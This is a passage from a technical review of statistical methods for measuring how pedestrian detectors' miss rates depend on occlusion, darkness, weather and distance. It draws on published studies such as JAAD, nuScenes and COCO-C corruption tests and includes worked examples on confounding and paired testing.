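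A search through hundreds of strata will turn up some that look bad by chance. Even a real weakness tends to look worse in the data that revealed it than in new data, so the tester should measure the miss rate again on fresh recordings. A search that finds nothing covers only the attributes that were labelled. If nobody labelled wet road surfaces, for example, the search cannot find a weakness on wet roads.

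Other methods group the failures first and describe them afterwards, so they can find weaknesses that nobody listed, but they are weaker at describing what they find. On the celebrity photographs, the top group from one such method, DOMINO, contained 64% of all the network's errors, which is too broad to suggest a single cause. *GH-ESD* (2025) combines the two approaches. It generates hypotheses about what goes wrong, uses a vision-language model to find the matching parts of the images, and then tests the hypotheses statistically. It includes a benchmark of weak strata that experts marked in the real failures of several detectors, so researchers can compare search methods without relying on invented data.

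### Occlusion and snow in the JAAD videos

The 2020 test by Gauerhof and colleagues is an early breakdown of results by size, occlusion and weather together. They trained a small network on JAAD, a public collection of videos filmed from cars in North America and Eastern Europe. Later detectors are much better, so the test's absolute figures are only of historical interest. The table gives log-average miss rates in per cent for all images and for the snowy ones.

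| Height in pixels | Not occluded: all | Snow | 25–75% occluded: all | Snow | Over 75% occluded: all | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 46.8 | 39.3 | 54.1 | 47.0 | 62.2 | 55.9 |
| 75–100 | 20.2 | 13.8 | 28.9 | 19.1 | 36.5 | 27.7 |
| 100–200 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 16.1 | 19.9 | 25.7 | 32.2 |
| 200–400 | 7.5 | 4.4 | 13.2 | 7.9 | 19.1 | 12.4 |
| 400–600 | 10.8 | – | 21.2 | 15.8 | 31.0 | 34.0 |

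At every height, the miss rate is higher for partly occluded people than for visible ones, and higher again for heavily occluded people. The total increase is 12 to 20 percentage points. Because these comparisons are between people of similar height, the increase cannot be explained only by occluded people being further away.

The detector did better in snow on people 50 to 100 pixels tall and on those 200 to 400 pixels tall, but worse on those in between. The most likely explanation is that each figure depends on a few videos, because any benefit from the pale background of lying snow would be unlikely to stop at 100 pixels and resume at 200. The images come from only five locations, and most of the videos come from one. The snowy videos may show an easier crossing, people in darker coats, or the same few pedestrians in frame after frame. The table compares snowy images with all images,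 including the snowy ones, so the gap between snow and no snow is probably wider than it suggests.

The test therefore does not show that snow makes detection easier, and its result does not apply to falling snow. Testing the effect of snow would require filming the same crossings with and without it, at many more places. Gauerhof and colleagues concluded that they needed more data to assess whether their detector met its requirement to work in all situations.

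### Hard to see, or rare in training?

A detector can do badly in fog because fog hides people, or because its training images contained hardly any fog. Bayzidi and colleagues tried to separate these two causes for 21 attributes. They trained six networks on simulated street scenes, trained five of them further on CityPersons, and tested them on pedestrians within 50 metres. For each attribute, they plotted recall against the attribute's value, over a histogram of how often each value occurred in the training data.

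An attribute is called "performance limiting" only if performance depends on it regardless of how common its values are in training. An attribute does not qualify if recall falls only at values with very few training examples. The sharpness of a person's outline qualifies because, in Smajić's curves, detection performance drops by 50% for the faintest outlines, although many pedestrians in the training data had outlines that faint.

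Bayzidi and colleagues judged nine attributes to be limiting: occlusion, distance, height in the image, crowding, fog, wet roads, and the strength of edges in the whole image, along the person's outline and in the background. Occlusion had the strongest effect. They rejected others, including brightness and contrast, but advised against ruling these out until the networks had been trained on more balanced data.

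The rejection of brightness is based on data without night scenes, so it does not show that detectors work as well at night. CityPersons contains only daytime images, and the darkest simulated scenes show sunrise and sunset. Even in the simulated scenes, Smajić found that detection performance dropped by about 10% when the sun was low. Time of day apparently captures something that an image's average grey value does not.

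The condition is also more useful for repairing a detector than for judging its safety. If a weakness comes from rare training data, engineers can collect more of that data, but if it persists with plenty of data, the detector may need another sensor. If a detector misses 15% of people in fog, the cause doesn't change the danger to them, so a detector can be dangerously sensitive to an attribute that fails the condition.

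The researchers decided which attributes were limiting by looking at the curves, because a correlation coefficient can be close to zero when recall collapses only at one end of the scale, as it does for faint outlines. But they set no numerical rule for how large a drop has to be or how many training examples are enough, which leaves much to judgement. Smajić's thesis covers the same 21 attributes, six networks and two datasets, with curves in a format designed by Bayzidi, but finds 16 limiting attributes instead of nine.

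The seven additional attributes include the shape of the box and the brightness of the pedestrian. The thesis attributes the performance drop for unusual box shapes at least partly to a lack of training data, which by its own definition is a reason to reject the attribute. Performance on brightly lit pedestrians fell by over 30% in the simulated images but did not fall in CityPersons. The thesis also counts only people classed as relevant to safety and accepts looser matches between boxes, which may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. Both studies agree on occlusion, fog and distance, and those conclusions look solid. A borderline attribute needs a limit fixed in advance, and preferably a second training run with more examples of the rare value.

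### How current detectors compare

The breakdown by Khoshkdahan and colleagues shows how much detectors can differ on the same people. At a threshold of 0.5, these are the rises in miss rate when a given joint is hidden, compared with people whose joint is visible:

| Detector | Overall miss rate | Rise, left ankle hidden | Rise, left shoulder hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFNet | 43.9% | 31.7 points | 15.8 points |
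| CSP | 35.8% | 24.0 points | 17.1 points |
| Cascade R-CNN | 8.1% | 8.8 points | 7.7 points |

Of the eight detectors, Cascade R-CNN also showed the smallest differences on every attribute, ahead of three versions of YOLOv12, a general-purpose detector from 2025. This may be partly because Cascade R-CNN's developers trained it on large and varied datasets before specialising it for pedestrians. The test used the dataset's training and validation images, because the labels of its test images are not public. The comparison is therefore fair only if no detector had already been trained on the images used.

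The effect of a single joint is harder to interpret. A parked car that hides an ankle often hides the knee and hip too, so the 31.7 points for ALFNet are not the effect of the ankle alone. The labels also count a joint as hidden when the person's own body covers it, as with one shoulder in a side view. The detectors missed people more often from the side, and a pedestrian crossing the road is usually side-on to the car. With nearly 195,000 pedestrians, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the researchers also report a measure of the difference's size that does not grow with the number of people.

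The newest comparison for weather is the November 2026 study by Mahin and colleagues, in which average precision fell by up to 63% at night. Its detectors were trained only on clear daytime images, so the result combines the difficulty of darkness with the absence of night images from training, two effects that Bayzidi and colleagues wanted to separate. The clear images also come from BDD100K and the others from ACDC, a dataset with different roads and traffic, so part of the fall may be unrelated to weather.

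Some of the groups are small. The study concludes that buses are the most sensitive class, but its fog images contain only 23 buses and its night images 57. The fog images contain 238 people, compared with 4,242 in the clear test images. The study's formula for the drop in performance also replaces any improvement with zero. An implausible gain, like the one for snow in JAAD, would therefore appear as no change, although such a gain is a useful warning that the groups differ in something other than the weather.

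## How can the effect of one attribute be separated from the others?

When groups of recordings differ in more than one attribute, a comparison between them can come out the wrong way round. Suppose a detector finds these shares of pedestrians:

| | Near | Far | Share of pedestrians who are far away | All pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 98% | 80% | 50% | 89% |
| Night | 95% | 60% | 10% | 91.5% |

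The night total is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. The detector is worse at night at both distances, but its night total is higher than its day total because nearly everyone recorded at night was close to the car. Distance confounds the comparison because it varies with daylight and also affects detection. This mix could arise if the night drives used narrow streets, or if the people who labelled the images could not see distant pedestrians in the dark.

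The 91.5% is still correct for a car that meets the same mix of near and far pedestrians at night. On a road where half the pedestrians are far away, the same detector finds only 77.5%. To measure the effect of darkness itself, or to apply the result to other roads, one has to separate darkness from distance.

### Comparing like with like

The simplest remedy is to compare day and night within each distance group. Darkness then adds 3 percentage points to the miss rate for near pedestrians and 20 for far ones. To get a single figure, the tester applies the same mix of near and far pedestrians to both rows of the table. Darkness adds 11.5 points if half the pedestrians are far away and 4.7 if a tenth are. Each figure is correct for its own mix, so an adjusted figure should always be reported with the mix used.

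*Occlusion for Free* separated occlusion from distance by repeating its test within three distance bands. In its test images, from the German street dataset KITTI, occluded pedestrians were 16.9 metres away on average and visible ones 13.2 metres, so a score meant to detect occlusion might have detected only distance. Over all distances, ranking pedestrians by true distance alone placed a heavily occluded one above a visible one 62% of the time. Within the bands, this fell to 46 to 59%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the occlusion score stayed at 89 to 93%, so distance does not explain the score's success.

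Matching can leave few pedestrians in a stratum, though, and the nearest band contained only ten heavily occluded ones. Five attributes with four levels each give 1,024 strata, most of which would be empty or nearly empty in any dataset. Matching also assumes that the day and night pedestrians within a stratum differ in nothing else that affects detection.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression copes with thin strata by assuming a formula that links them. Let p be the probability of a miss, let N be 1 at night and 0 by day, and let F be 1 for far pedestrians and 0 for near ones. Then

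ln[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁N + β₂F + β₃NF.

The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds of a miss. The last term is an interaction, which lets the effect of darkness differ between near and far pedestrians. For the invented detector, β₀ = −3.89, β₁ = 0.95, β₂ = 2.51 and β₃ = 0.03. Darkness therefore multiplies the odds of missing a near pedestrian by e^β₁ = e^0.95, or about 2.6. Without the two terms that contain F, the same data give a factor of 0.75, which wrongly suggests that darkness lowers the odds by a quarter.

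Darkness multiplies the odds of a miss by about the same factor for near pedestrians (2.6) as for far ones (2.7), so the interaction between darkness and distance in the regression is almost zero. But darkness adds 3 misses per hundred near pedestrians and 20 per hundred far ones. Regression results therefore need to be converted back into miss rates before they are compared with a sensitivity margin.

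The formula can also mislead if it leaves out a real interaction between attributes. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that they missed children more often than adults, by an average of 22 percentage points by day and 25 at night. A formula without a term for children at night would give a single compromise figure for the day and night gaps. Children are also smaller in the image, so part of the gap may be an effect of size. For attributes measured on a scale, such as fog density, the formula also assumes that the logarithm of the odds changes linearly, which is a poor fit if the harm comes early on the scale, as in the fog test on drones.

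A regression coefficient describes a variable's effect when only the other variables in the formula are held fixed. *Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety* (2025), a study of whether drivers give way to pedestrians, found that its regression and its raw totals disagreed about several variables, including the distance to the nearest school. It attributed the disagreement to confounding and relied on the regression. That is reasonable only if the regression includes the variables that distort the totals.

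A tester who wants to measure the full effect of darkness should adjust for variables that happen to accompany it, such as distance and location, but not for variables it affects. For example, darkness harms detection partly by lowering the contrast between a person and the background. If the formula includes contrast, the coefficient for night shrinks because it no longer includes that part of the harm.

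### Rank correlation and mutual information

Some measures, such as Kendall's tau, don't require a formula for how the outcome depends on the attribute. The tester takes every pair of pedestrians and checks whether the one with the higher attribute value also has the better outcome. Tau is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total number of pairs, with a correction for ties. It runs from −1 to 1. Because tau assumes that the relationship goes in one direction, it can miss an effect that changes direction. For example, detectors find people more easily from the front or back than from the side, so recall falls and then rises again as a person turns.

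Mutual information measures how far knowledge of an attribute reduces the uncertainty about the outcome. For an attribute x and an outcome y, it is

I = Σ p(x, y) ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

summed over all combinations of values. It is zero only if the two are independent, so it registers a relationship of any shape, but it gives no direction.

Both measures usually take one attribute at a time, which leaves them open to confounding. In the invented data, with equal numbers of pedestrians by day and night, tau between night and detection is +0.04, which has the wrong sign. Both measures can also be zero for an attribute that matters only in combination with another. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give an abstract case in which the outcome depends on whether two coin flips differ, so neither flip alone has any association with it. The same could happen with pedestrians.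 Suppose a detector misses 5% of people whose coat is much brighter or darker than the background and 25% of people whose coat matches it, and that all four combinations of dark or bright coat and dark or bright background are equally common. It then misses 15% of people in dark coats and 15% in bright ones. The mutual information between coat colour and misses is exactly zero, although a change of coat can raise the miss rate fivefold.

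### Random forests and Shapley values

A random forest can find such combinations without the tester specifying them in advance. It consists of many decision trees, each a series of questions such as "more than 30 metres away?" and "more than half hidden?", and it averages their predictions. The tester trains it to predict from the attributes alone whether the detector will miss an object. The tester then uses the forest as a substitute for the detector and measures how much each attribute contributes to the forest's predictions.

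Shapley values are the usual way to answer that. For one object, reveal its attributes one by one, note how far the prediction moves each time, and average over every possible order. For an attribute f among n attributes,

φ(f) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [M(S and f) − M(S)],

where S runs over all sets of the other attributes, |S| is the number of attributes in the set, and M(S) is the average prediction when only the attributes in S are known. An object's Shapley values add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction.

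The invented detector shows how this can go wrong. With equal numbers of pedestrians by day and night, its average miss rate is 9.75%. For a near pedestrian at night, the miss rate is 5%. If night is revealed first, the prediction falls from 9.75% to 8.5%. If distance is revealed first, adding night raises the prediction from 3.9% to 5%. The average of the two steps is −0.1 points, so darkness seems to help slightly, even though it makes the detector miss near pedestrians two and a half times as often as by day. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes the same fault in a medical example, where a breakfast rich in carbohydrates appears to lower the probability of diabetes only because it is an alternative explanation for high blood sugar.

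Another way to calculate M(S) is to fill in the unknown attributes without regard to the known ones. In this example it gives +3.6 points, which has the right sign. But when attributes are correlated, this method uses the forest's predictions for combinations that hardly exist, such as a person 50 metres away who fills the image, and those predictions are unreliable.

To rank attributes over a whole dataset, people usually average the absolute Shapley values. The detector here misses 20% of distant people by day and 40% at night, but the average is only 0.8 points for night, compared with 7.9 for distance, so a reader might wrongly conclude that darkness hardly matters. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) also objects that the size of a Shapley value corresponds to nothing tangible, such as a share of explained variance, and that an irrelevant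 variable can receive credit because it is correlated with a relevant one.

The ranking of attributes can also change with distance. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same 187,544 objects and trained a tree-based model to predict which of the two would find each object. Over all objects, the number of lidar points ranked first, then distance, then object type. When the researchers calculated Shapley values separately in four distance bands, no band had that order. The number of lidar points ranked first within 10 metres, object type from 10 to 30 metres, object volume from 30 to 50 metres, and distance beyond 50 metres.

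### Shares of variance

Sobol indices divide the variation in an output among its inputs. If Y is the miss probability and X an attribute, the first-order index is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y),

the share of the variance that X explains alone. A second-order index gives the additional share that two attributes explain through their interaction, and the total index of an attribute adds up every share in which it takes part. In the coat example, the first-order indices of coat and background are both zero, and the interaction accounts for all the variance.

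Calculating the indices takes many evaluations of the model. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, used 65,536 sample points for a tiny network with eight inputs, and they consider the method practically impossible for the large networks used in computer vision. The obstacle for those networks is the number of pixels, whereas a tester who treats the detector as a function of light, fog, distance and occlusion has only a few inputs. *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) also describes a shortcut that fits a polynomial to the model and calculates the indices from its coefficients.

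The harder problem with recordings is that Sobol indices assume independent inputs, as *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a comparative case study* (2024) points out. In traffic, rain comes with clouds and wet roads, and a tester cannot use a recording to test a combination it doesn't contain. Sobol indices are therefore better suited to simulation.

Even with independent inputs, an attribute's small share of the variance does not show that a detector has low sensitivity to it. Suppose that fog adds 45 percentage points to a detector's miss rate and a long distance adds 20, that the two effects are additive, and that half of all pedestrians are far away. An attribute with two values contributes q(1 − q)d² to the variance, where q is the share of pedestrians it affects and d is the size of its effect. Distance contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.01. If one pedestrian in a thousand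 is in fog, fog contributes 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.45² = 0.0002, which is 2% of the total. If half of them are in fog, its share is 84%, although the detector is just as sensitive to fog as before.

Tau, mutual information and average Shapley values also average over the data, so they have the same weakness. They measure how much of the variation in this dataset is associated with an attribute. A sensitivity margin applies to the 45 points, and the rarity of fog enters the risk calculation separately.

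### What the methods found on nuScenes

The two most thorough applications to driving use the same public recordings, described in *nuScenes* (2019) by Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues. The recordings consist of 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, captured with cameras, lidar and radar, with objects labelled twice per second. Of the labelled frames, 19.4% show rain and 11.6% were recorded at night.

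Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer (2020), in *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection*, examined 22 attributes with three camera detectors that are now dated. They sorted about 120,000 objects of all kinds, mostly cars, into groups by each attribute and took the difference in recall between the best group and the worst, leaving out groups of 100 objects or fewer. These are some of the differences, in percentage points:

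| Attribute | SSD | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the object's box | 84 | 89 | 88 |
| Occlusion | 38 | 48 | 41 |
| Distance | 29 | 30 | 37 |
| Night | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Rain | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Glare | 4 | 1 | 1 |

These are raw differences, each confounded with the rest. To separate the effects, the researchers dropped attributes that the others could predict, which left 15, then trained a random forest for each detector and used Shapley values to rank the attributes. Occlusion came first, the type of object second and rain last. Box size, which had the widest range in the table, came third, probably because some of its effect is credited to distance and the type of object. Night is not in the ranking because the researchers had removed it as a near-duplicate of time of day, which came tenth.

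The forests correctly predicted whether the detector would find an object in 81 to 85% of cases. The forest for RetinaNet was right 83% of the time, but always predicting "found" would have been right 69% of the time, and the forest identified only 73% of the misses. The researchers split the forest's data by image, so successive images of one scene can fall in both the training and test sets, which would inflate the accuracy. Cao and colleagues avoided this by keeping all images of a scene in the same set.

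Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024), in *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, focused on pedestrians and compared three camera detectors with three lidar detectors. A detection counted if it was within 2 metres of the person's true position. At the thresholds chosen for each detector, the camera detectors found 52 to 57% of pedestrians and the lidar detectors 63 to 85%. The researchers calculated Kendall's tau and mutual information for each attribute, then trained random forests and interpreted them with Shapley values.

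All three methods show that the camera detectors depend mostly on distance, apparent size and occlusion. The lidar detectors depend more on whether the person is moving, and more often miss people who are standing, sitting or lying down. Weather, time of day and location showed no strong monotonic relationship with misses for any of the six detectors.

The methods give different results for PointPillars, one of the lidar detectors. Mutual information ranks a person's movement and speed as very important, while Shapley values give them little importance and rank the length of the person's box first. A walking person has a longer box than a standing one, so the forest may have used length as a substitute for movement. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that several forests can predict equally well while relying on the attributes differently, and that the results do not necessarily show causes.

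### Insensitive detectors or thin data?

The weak relationship with weather and time of day could mean that the detectors are insensitive to them, or that the recordings and measures could not reveal the sensitivity. Which explanation applies depends on the attribute.

For darkness and camera detectors, insensitivity is the wrong conclusion. Ponn and colleagues found recall 11 to 15 points lower at night in the same dataset. *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions* (2021) measured a larger fall with YOLOv3, an older camera detector, whose average precision on nuScenes dropped from 66.8% by day to 41.7% at night. Tau conceals effects of this size when the attribute is rare. For an attribute with two values, it equals

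tau = d × √[q(1 − q) / (r(1 − r))],

where d is the difference in recall, q the share of pedestrians with the attribute and r the overall recall. With a loss of 12 points at night, 11.6% of pedestrians recorded at night and an overall recall of 54%, tau is only about −0.08, a short bar on a chart next to distance. If 1% of the pedestrians were recorded at night, it would be −0.02.

Lidar detectors may be insensitive to darkness, since a lidar supplies its own light. In the 2021 comparison, the average precision of PointPillars was about 3% higher at night. Darkness is unlikely to help a lidar that much, so the night scenes were probably a little easier in some other way.

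For rain, the recordings show only that detectors lose little performance when it is light. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) also found slight losses for three detectors in the rainy scenes of nuScenes, but warned that heavy rain could be much worse. Kuznietsov and colleagues checked the weather records for their scenes and found at most 3.4 millimetres of rain per hour, whereas heavy rain starts at about 6. Visibility never fell below 6.3 kilometres, and fog means less than half a kilometre. The temperature never fell below 21.7°C. The recordings therefore cannot show how detectors perform in fog, snow or heavy rain.

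The validation set also has few independent weather samples, because its roughly 6,000 labelled frames come from only 150 scenes and the recorded weather stays the same throughout each scene. If night and rain are as common there as in the whole dataset, about 17 scenes were recorded at night and 29 in rain, giving under six minutes of night driving. The weather figures come from the nearest weather station, perhaps kilometres away. With so few scenes, a value such as the wind direction can almost identify the scene, which may be why it had one of the larger effects on the lidar detectors' false alarms. Other datasets can fill some of these gaps, such as the one introduced in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019), which includes heavy snow, rain and fog.

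### What recorded data cannot show, however modelled

Raskutti and colleagues give three conditions for treating an association as the effect of changing an attribute. The attribute must have been assigned at random, or at least independently of everything else that affects the outcome. Every value of interest must occur, and a recorded value must have the same effect as one that somebody sets deliberately. Recorded driving fails the first condition, because nobody assigns darkness to streets at random, and it often fails the second.

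If the data contain no fog, a model's predicted miss rate for fog is not evidence of fog's effect. A regression extends its fitted curve, so its prediction comes from the formula, and a random forest predicts the same miss rate for fog as for the haziest air in the data.

An analysis cannot adjust for attributes that nobody recorded. Suppose darkness makes a detector miss five more pedestrians in every hundred, but the night recordings come from streets where pedestrians are easier to detect, which reduces misses by the same amount. The miss rate is then the same by day and by night, and if the labels don't describe the streets, no method can recover the effect of darkness from them. Labels for a whole scene are also too coarse. Cao and colleagues left light and weather out of their analysis because one tag for a rainy scene cannot explain why the camera detected one pedestrian and missed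 another. They would need an estimate of the light on each object, which they say no dataset provides.

Some people are missing from the labels. In nuScenes, annotators labelled an object only if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it. A pedestrian whom neither sensor registered is therefore in no stratum, and a detector's score does not fall if it misses that person. If bad weather hides more people from all the sensors at once, the measured effect of the weather is too small.

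A higher miss rate in the night recordings is a safety problem whatever the cause. If a detector misses no more people at night than by day, it may have low sensitivity to lighting, or the night recordings may have easier streets or missing labels. Recordings are therefore better for finding a weakness than for ruling one out. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) similarly argues that analysing errors after the fact leaves environmental factors entangled, and instead generates images in which one attribute changes and the others stay fixed. The tester can then set the attribute directly and run a paired test.

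## What does altering only the lighting or occlusion of an image show?

A tester can take a daytime photograph with labelled pedestrians, darken it with software, and run the detector on both versions. The street, the people, their distance and their clothes are identical in the two images, so they cannot explain a difference in the results. If the detector finds someone in the original but misses the same person in the darkened copy, the darkening caused the miss. A real night might not cause the same miss if the darkened copy does not closely resemble a photograph taken at night.

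### From one image to a graded test

The method dates to two 2019 benchmarks. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich altered the photographs of a standard image-recognition test with 15 "corruptions", including fog, snow, blur and noise, each at five strengths. Claudio Michaelis and colleagues then applied the same corruptions to street scenes and to COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs for testing object detectors. The altered version of COCO is called COCO-C.

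The tester starts with labelled images from the reference condition and sets the detector's confidence threshold on separate clean images. Software then alters each labelled image at several strengths, and the tester records whether the detector found each person in each version. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a test of detectors that look for missing people from drones, keeps the same threshold for every version, as a system in use has to. The hand-drawn boxes stay valid as long as nothing in the image moves, but a few standard corruptions warp the image. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* that part of the drop in measured performance then comes from boxes that no longer fit.

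The simplest way to darken an image is to multiply every pixel value by a constant. *RESBev* (2026), a study of driving perception, uses factors of 0.85, 0.325 and 0.3 for its three strengths, the last two of which are almost the same. Vinaykumar and Kamasani imitate the camera more closely. They convert pixel values back into amounts of light, cut the light to 33%, 13% or 4.5% (a loss of 1.6, 2.9 or 4.5 stops, where each stop halves the light), add a blue tint and the random noise a sensor produces in low light, and convert the result back into an image.

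For fog, the usual formula is

altered pixel = t × original pixel + (1 − t) × fog colour,

where t is the share of light that gets through. In real fog t falls with distance. If 74% of the light gets through 20 metres of fog, 47% gets through 50 metres, so distant people fade first. An alteration that lays the same veil over the whole image ignores this. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 61 detectors on COCO with the 2019 corruptions and with a newer set that uses estimated distances. Under most corruptions the detectors got clearly worse but still worked, whereas in the distance-based fog they failed almost completely. Detectors that did better on average under the flat corruptions also did better under the distance-based ones, so flat corruptions may be good enough for ranking detectors. They are a poor guide to how much a detector loses in fog.

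### Counting the people who change

Suppose a tester darkens images of 2,000 pedestrians and gets these counts:

| | Found in darkened image | Missed in darkened image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in original | 1,850 | 90 | 1,940 |
| Missed in original | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 1,880 | 120 | 2,000 |

The miss rate rises from 3% to 6%. Only the people whose result changed affect the difference, which is (90 − 30) / 2,000 = 3 percentage points. For the 30 people found only in the darkened image, the detector's confidence is usually close to the threshold, where almost any change to the image can push it either way, so these cases are not a mistake in the test.

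Let b be the number of people lost (90), c the number gained (30) and n the total. The standard error of the difference is

√[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n = √(120 − 1.8) / 2,000 = 0.54 percentage points.

The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side, or about 1.9 to 4.1 points. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for such a table, uses the statistic

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 60² / 120 = 30.

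If darkening had no net effect, the 120 changes would split roughly evenly, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. A value of 30 would occur about once in 20 million tests.

McNemar's test can show that there is an effect, but not that the effect is small. Suppose a tester has only 100 pedestrians, and darkening the images makes the model lose four detections and gain one. The statistic is 1.8, which is not significant, yet the estimated loss is again 3 points and the interval runs up to 7. A claim of low sensitivity therefore has to rest on the interval. The larger test would not meet a sensitivity margin of 4 points, because its interval reaches 4.1.

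A paired test needs fewer people because some people are hard to find in any light, like the 30 whom the detector missed both times. If the tester had photographed one group of 2,000 people by day and a different group in the dark, one group might have contained more of these hard cases by chance. With the same miss rates, the interval would have been 1.7 to 4.3 points. Matching the precision of the paired test would have taken about 2,900 people in each group, or 5,800 in total instead of 2,000. Pairing helps more when most of the changes are in the same direction. If darkening had made the detector miss 60 people it had found by day, and find none it had missed, the loss would still be 3 points, but the interval would shrink to 2.3 to 3.7.

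Pairing does not help with successive frames. If the 2,000 pedestrians are 100 people seen in 20 frames each, the interval is far too narrow, and the tester has to calculate it from the 100 encounters instead. Vinaykumar and Kamasani calculate their intervals by repeatedly resampling the test images. One of their two datasets consists of frames from drone videos, so its intervals are probably too narrow.

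A paired test can also count false alarms, which a breakdown by attributes of the person cannot. In the drone study, simulated glare on water did most of its harm by raising Faster R-CNN's false alarms, from 33 to 655 on the same 862 images.

### Relative scores and uneven strengths

Papers in this field mostly report relative performance under corruption, the average score over all corruptions and strengths divided by the score on clean images. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), which proposes a training method to make networks more robust, gives average precision on COCO (clean) and COCO-C (corrupted). Faster R-CNN falls from 37.6 to 17.5, keeping 47% of its clean score, and YOLOv8s falls from 46.1 to 25.5, keeping 55%. With the new training, YOLOv8s scores 27.0 on the corrupted images and keeps 60%, but almost a third of the improvement in the ratio comes from its clean score dropping to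 45.0.

The larger problem for a safety analysis is that a score averaged over 15 corruptions, including fog and image compression, gives little information about any single attribute. To compare a result with a sensitivity margin, testers need the change in miss rate for one attribute at a fixed threshold.

They also need a meaningful scale, and the standard levels from 1 to 5 do not provide one. Becker and colleagues measured how much each level changes 5,000 COCO images. They used a standard measure of pixel difference in decibels, where a lower figure means a stronger change. Gaussian noise runs from 22.3 at level 1 to 10.6 at level 5. Fog runs only from 13.9 to 11.8, so its mildest level already causes most of the change. Level 3 of the colour-saturation corruption even changes the image less than level 2. A slope in points per level therefore has no fixed meaning, and level 3 fog cannot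 be compared with level 3 noise.

Physical units such as stops are better, but equal physical changes do not necessarily make detection equally difficult. Vinaykumar and Kamasani's strongest smoke and strongest dust reduce an image's contrast almost equally, but YOLOv11 found 39% of people through the smoke and only 6% through the dust. The length of a blur relative to the size of the person also matters. Their software scales blur length to image size, so the blur is 100 pixels long in one dataset and 16 in the other, although the people are about equally large in both. YOLOv11 found almost nobody in the first dataset and 48% of people in the second. A result for blur or rain is hard to apply elsewhere unless the tester reports the height of the people in pixels.

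### What current detectors lose

These are the miss rates from the drone study for the second dataset, which shows 1,097 actors posing as lost or injured people. Every detector had a fixed threshold, chosen on clean images.

| Detector | Original | 1.6 stops darker | 2.9 stops darker | 4.5 stops darker | Heaviest rain | Strongest flood water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 12.1% | 58.1% | 92.3% | 100% | 22.2% | 51.1% |
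| RT-DETR | 11.2% | 74.0% | 98.7% | 100% | 16.0% | 54.1% |
| YOLOv11 | 10.9% | 81.6% | 99.3% | 100% | 14.5% | 50.5% |

Of the nine alterations, the flood water comes closest to occlusion, because it is a semi-transparent layer over roughly 40% of the image at this strength. Average precision, which covers all thresholds, also fell to almost zero in the dark, so the choice of threshold does not explain the collapse. At the mildest darkness, many of the people could still be detected, since Faster R-CNN found 42% of them while YOLOv11 found 18%. At the strongest, the sensor noise may have destroyed much of the information.

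*Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Pettersen and Zhu, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result for darkness. Pettersen and Zhu increased the strength of seven alterations in steps of 2.5% and recorded the strength at which each detector's output first differed from its output on the original image. They tested four detectors, including YOLOv11s and Faster R-CNN, on 100 images, 60 of them from dashboard cameras. On average, the first failure came at 89 to 99% of full darkening, compared with 54 to 70% for fog and 13 to 37% for snow.

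The difference probably comes from the tests. Pettersen and Zhu's software darkens the pixels without adding sensor noise, and they count only the best-recognised object in each image, which will often be large and close. The drone study adds noise and counts every person, most of whom appear small in the images. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of detectors that accept free-text descriptions of objects, found that larger objects survive image noise better and that robustness falls once an image contains more than about three objects. A detector that can still find one large car in a darkened image may therefore miss a row of distant pedestrians.

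An operating limit has to be based on the images that fail earliest, not on the average point of first failure. Pettersen and Zhu report that Faster R-CNN first fails at an average fog thickness of 70%, and conclude that relying on it becomes dangerous above that thickness. But the standard deviation across images is 18 points, so if the failure points are roughly normally distributed, one image in six fails before 52%. A limit is hard to estimate from 100 images because they include few of these early failures.

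A test meant to vary the strength of an effect can end up varying something else. *Investigating the Impact of Environmental Factors on Autonomous Vehicle Sensors* (2025) compared YOLOv8 through YOLOv12 on 558 road images with simulated water drops, mud and sun glare on the lens. YOLOv10 had the best balance of misses and false alarms, and YOLOv12 missed slightly fewer objects under heavy mud and glare. For drops and mud, however, the researchers set the five strengths through the software's probability parameter, which normally determines how many images get the effect, not how strong it is. If it did so here, the mildest mud level left about 80% of the images clean, and the levels don't compare the same images under increasing amounts of mud.

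### Hiding half a pedestrian

For occlusion, the tester can cover part of each person with a plain patch. The tester then knows exactly how much of the person is hidden, whereas for real occlusion this has to be estimated. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues used this method in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (2019) to examine the internal workings of a detector. They trained SqueezeNet, a small network, on CityPersons and masked the lower half of every pedestrian it detected in 383 images from Munich.

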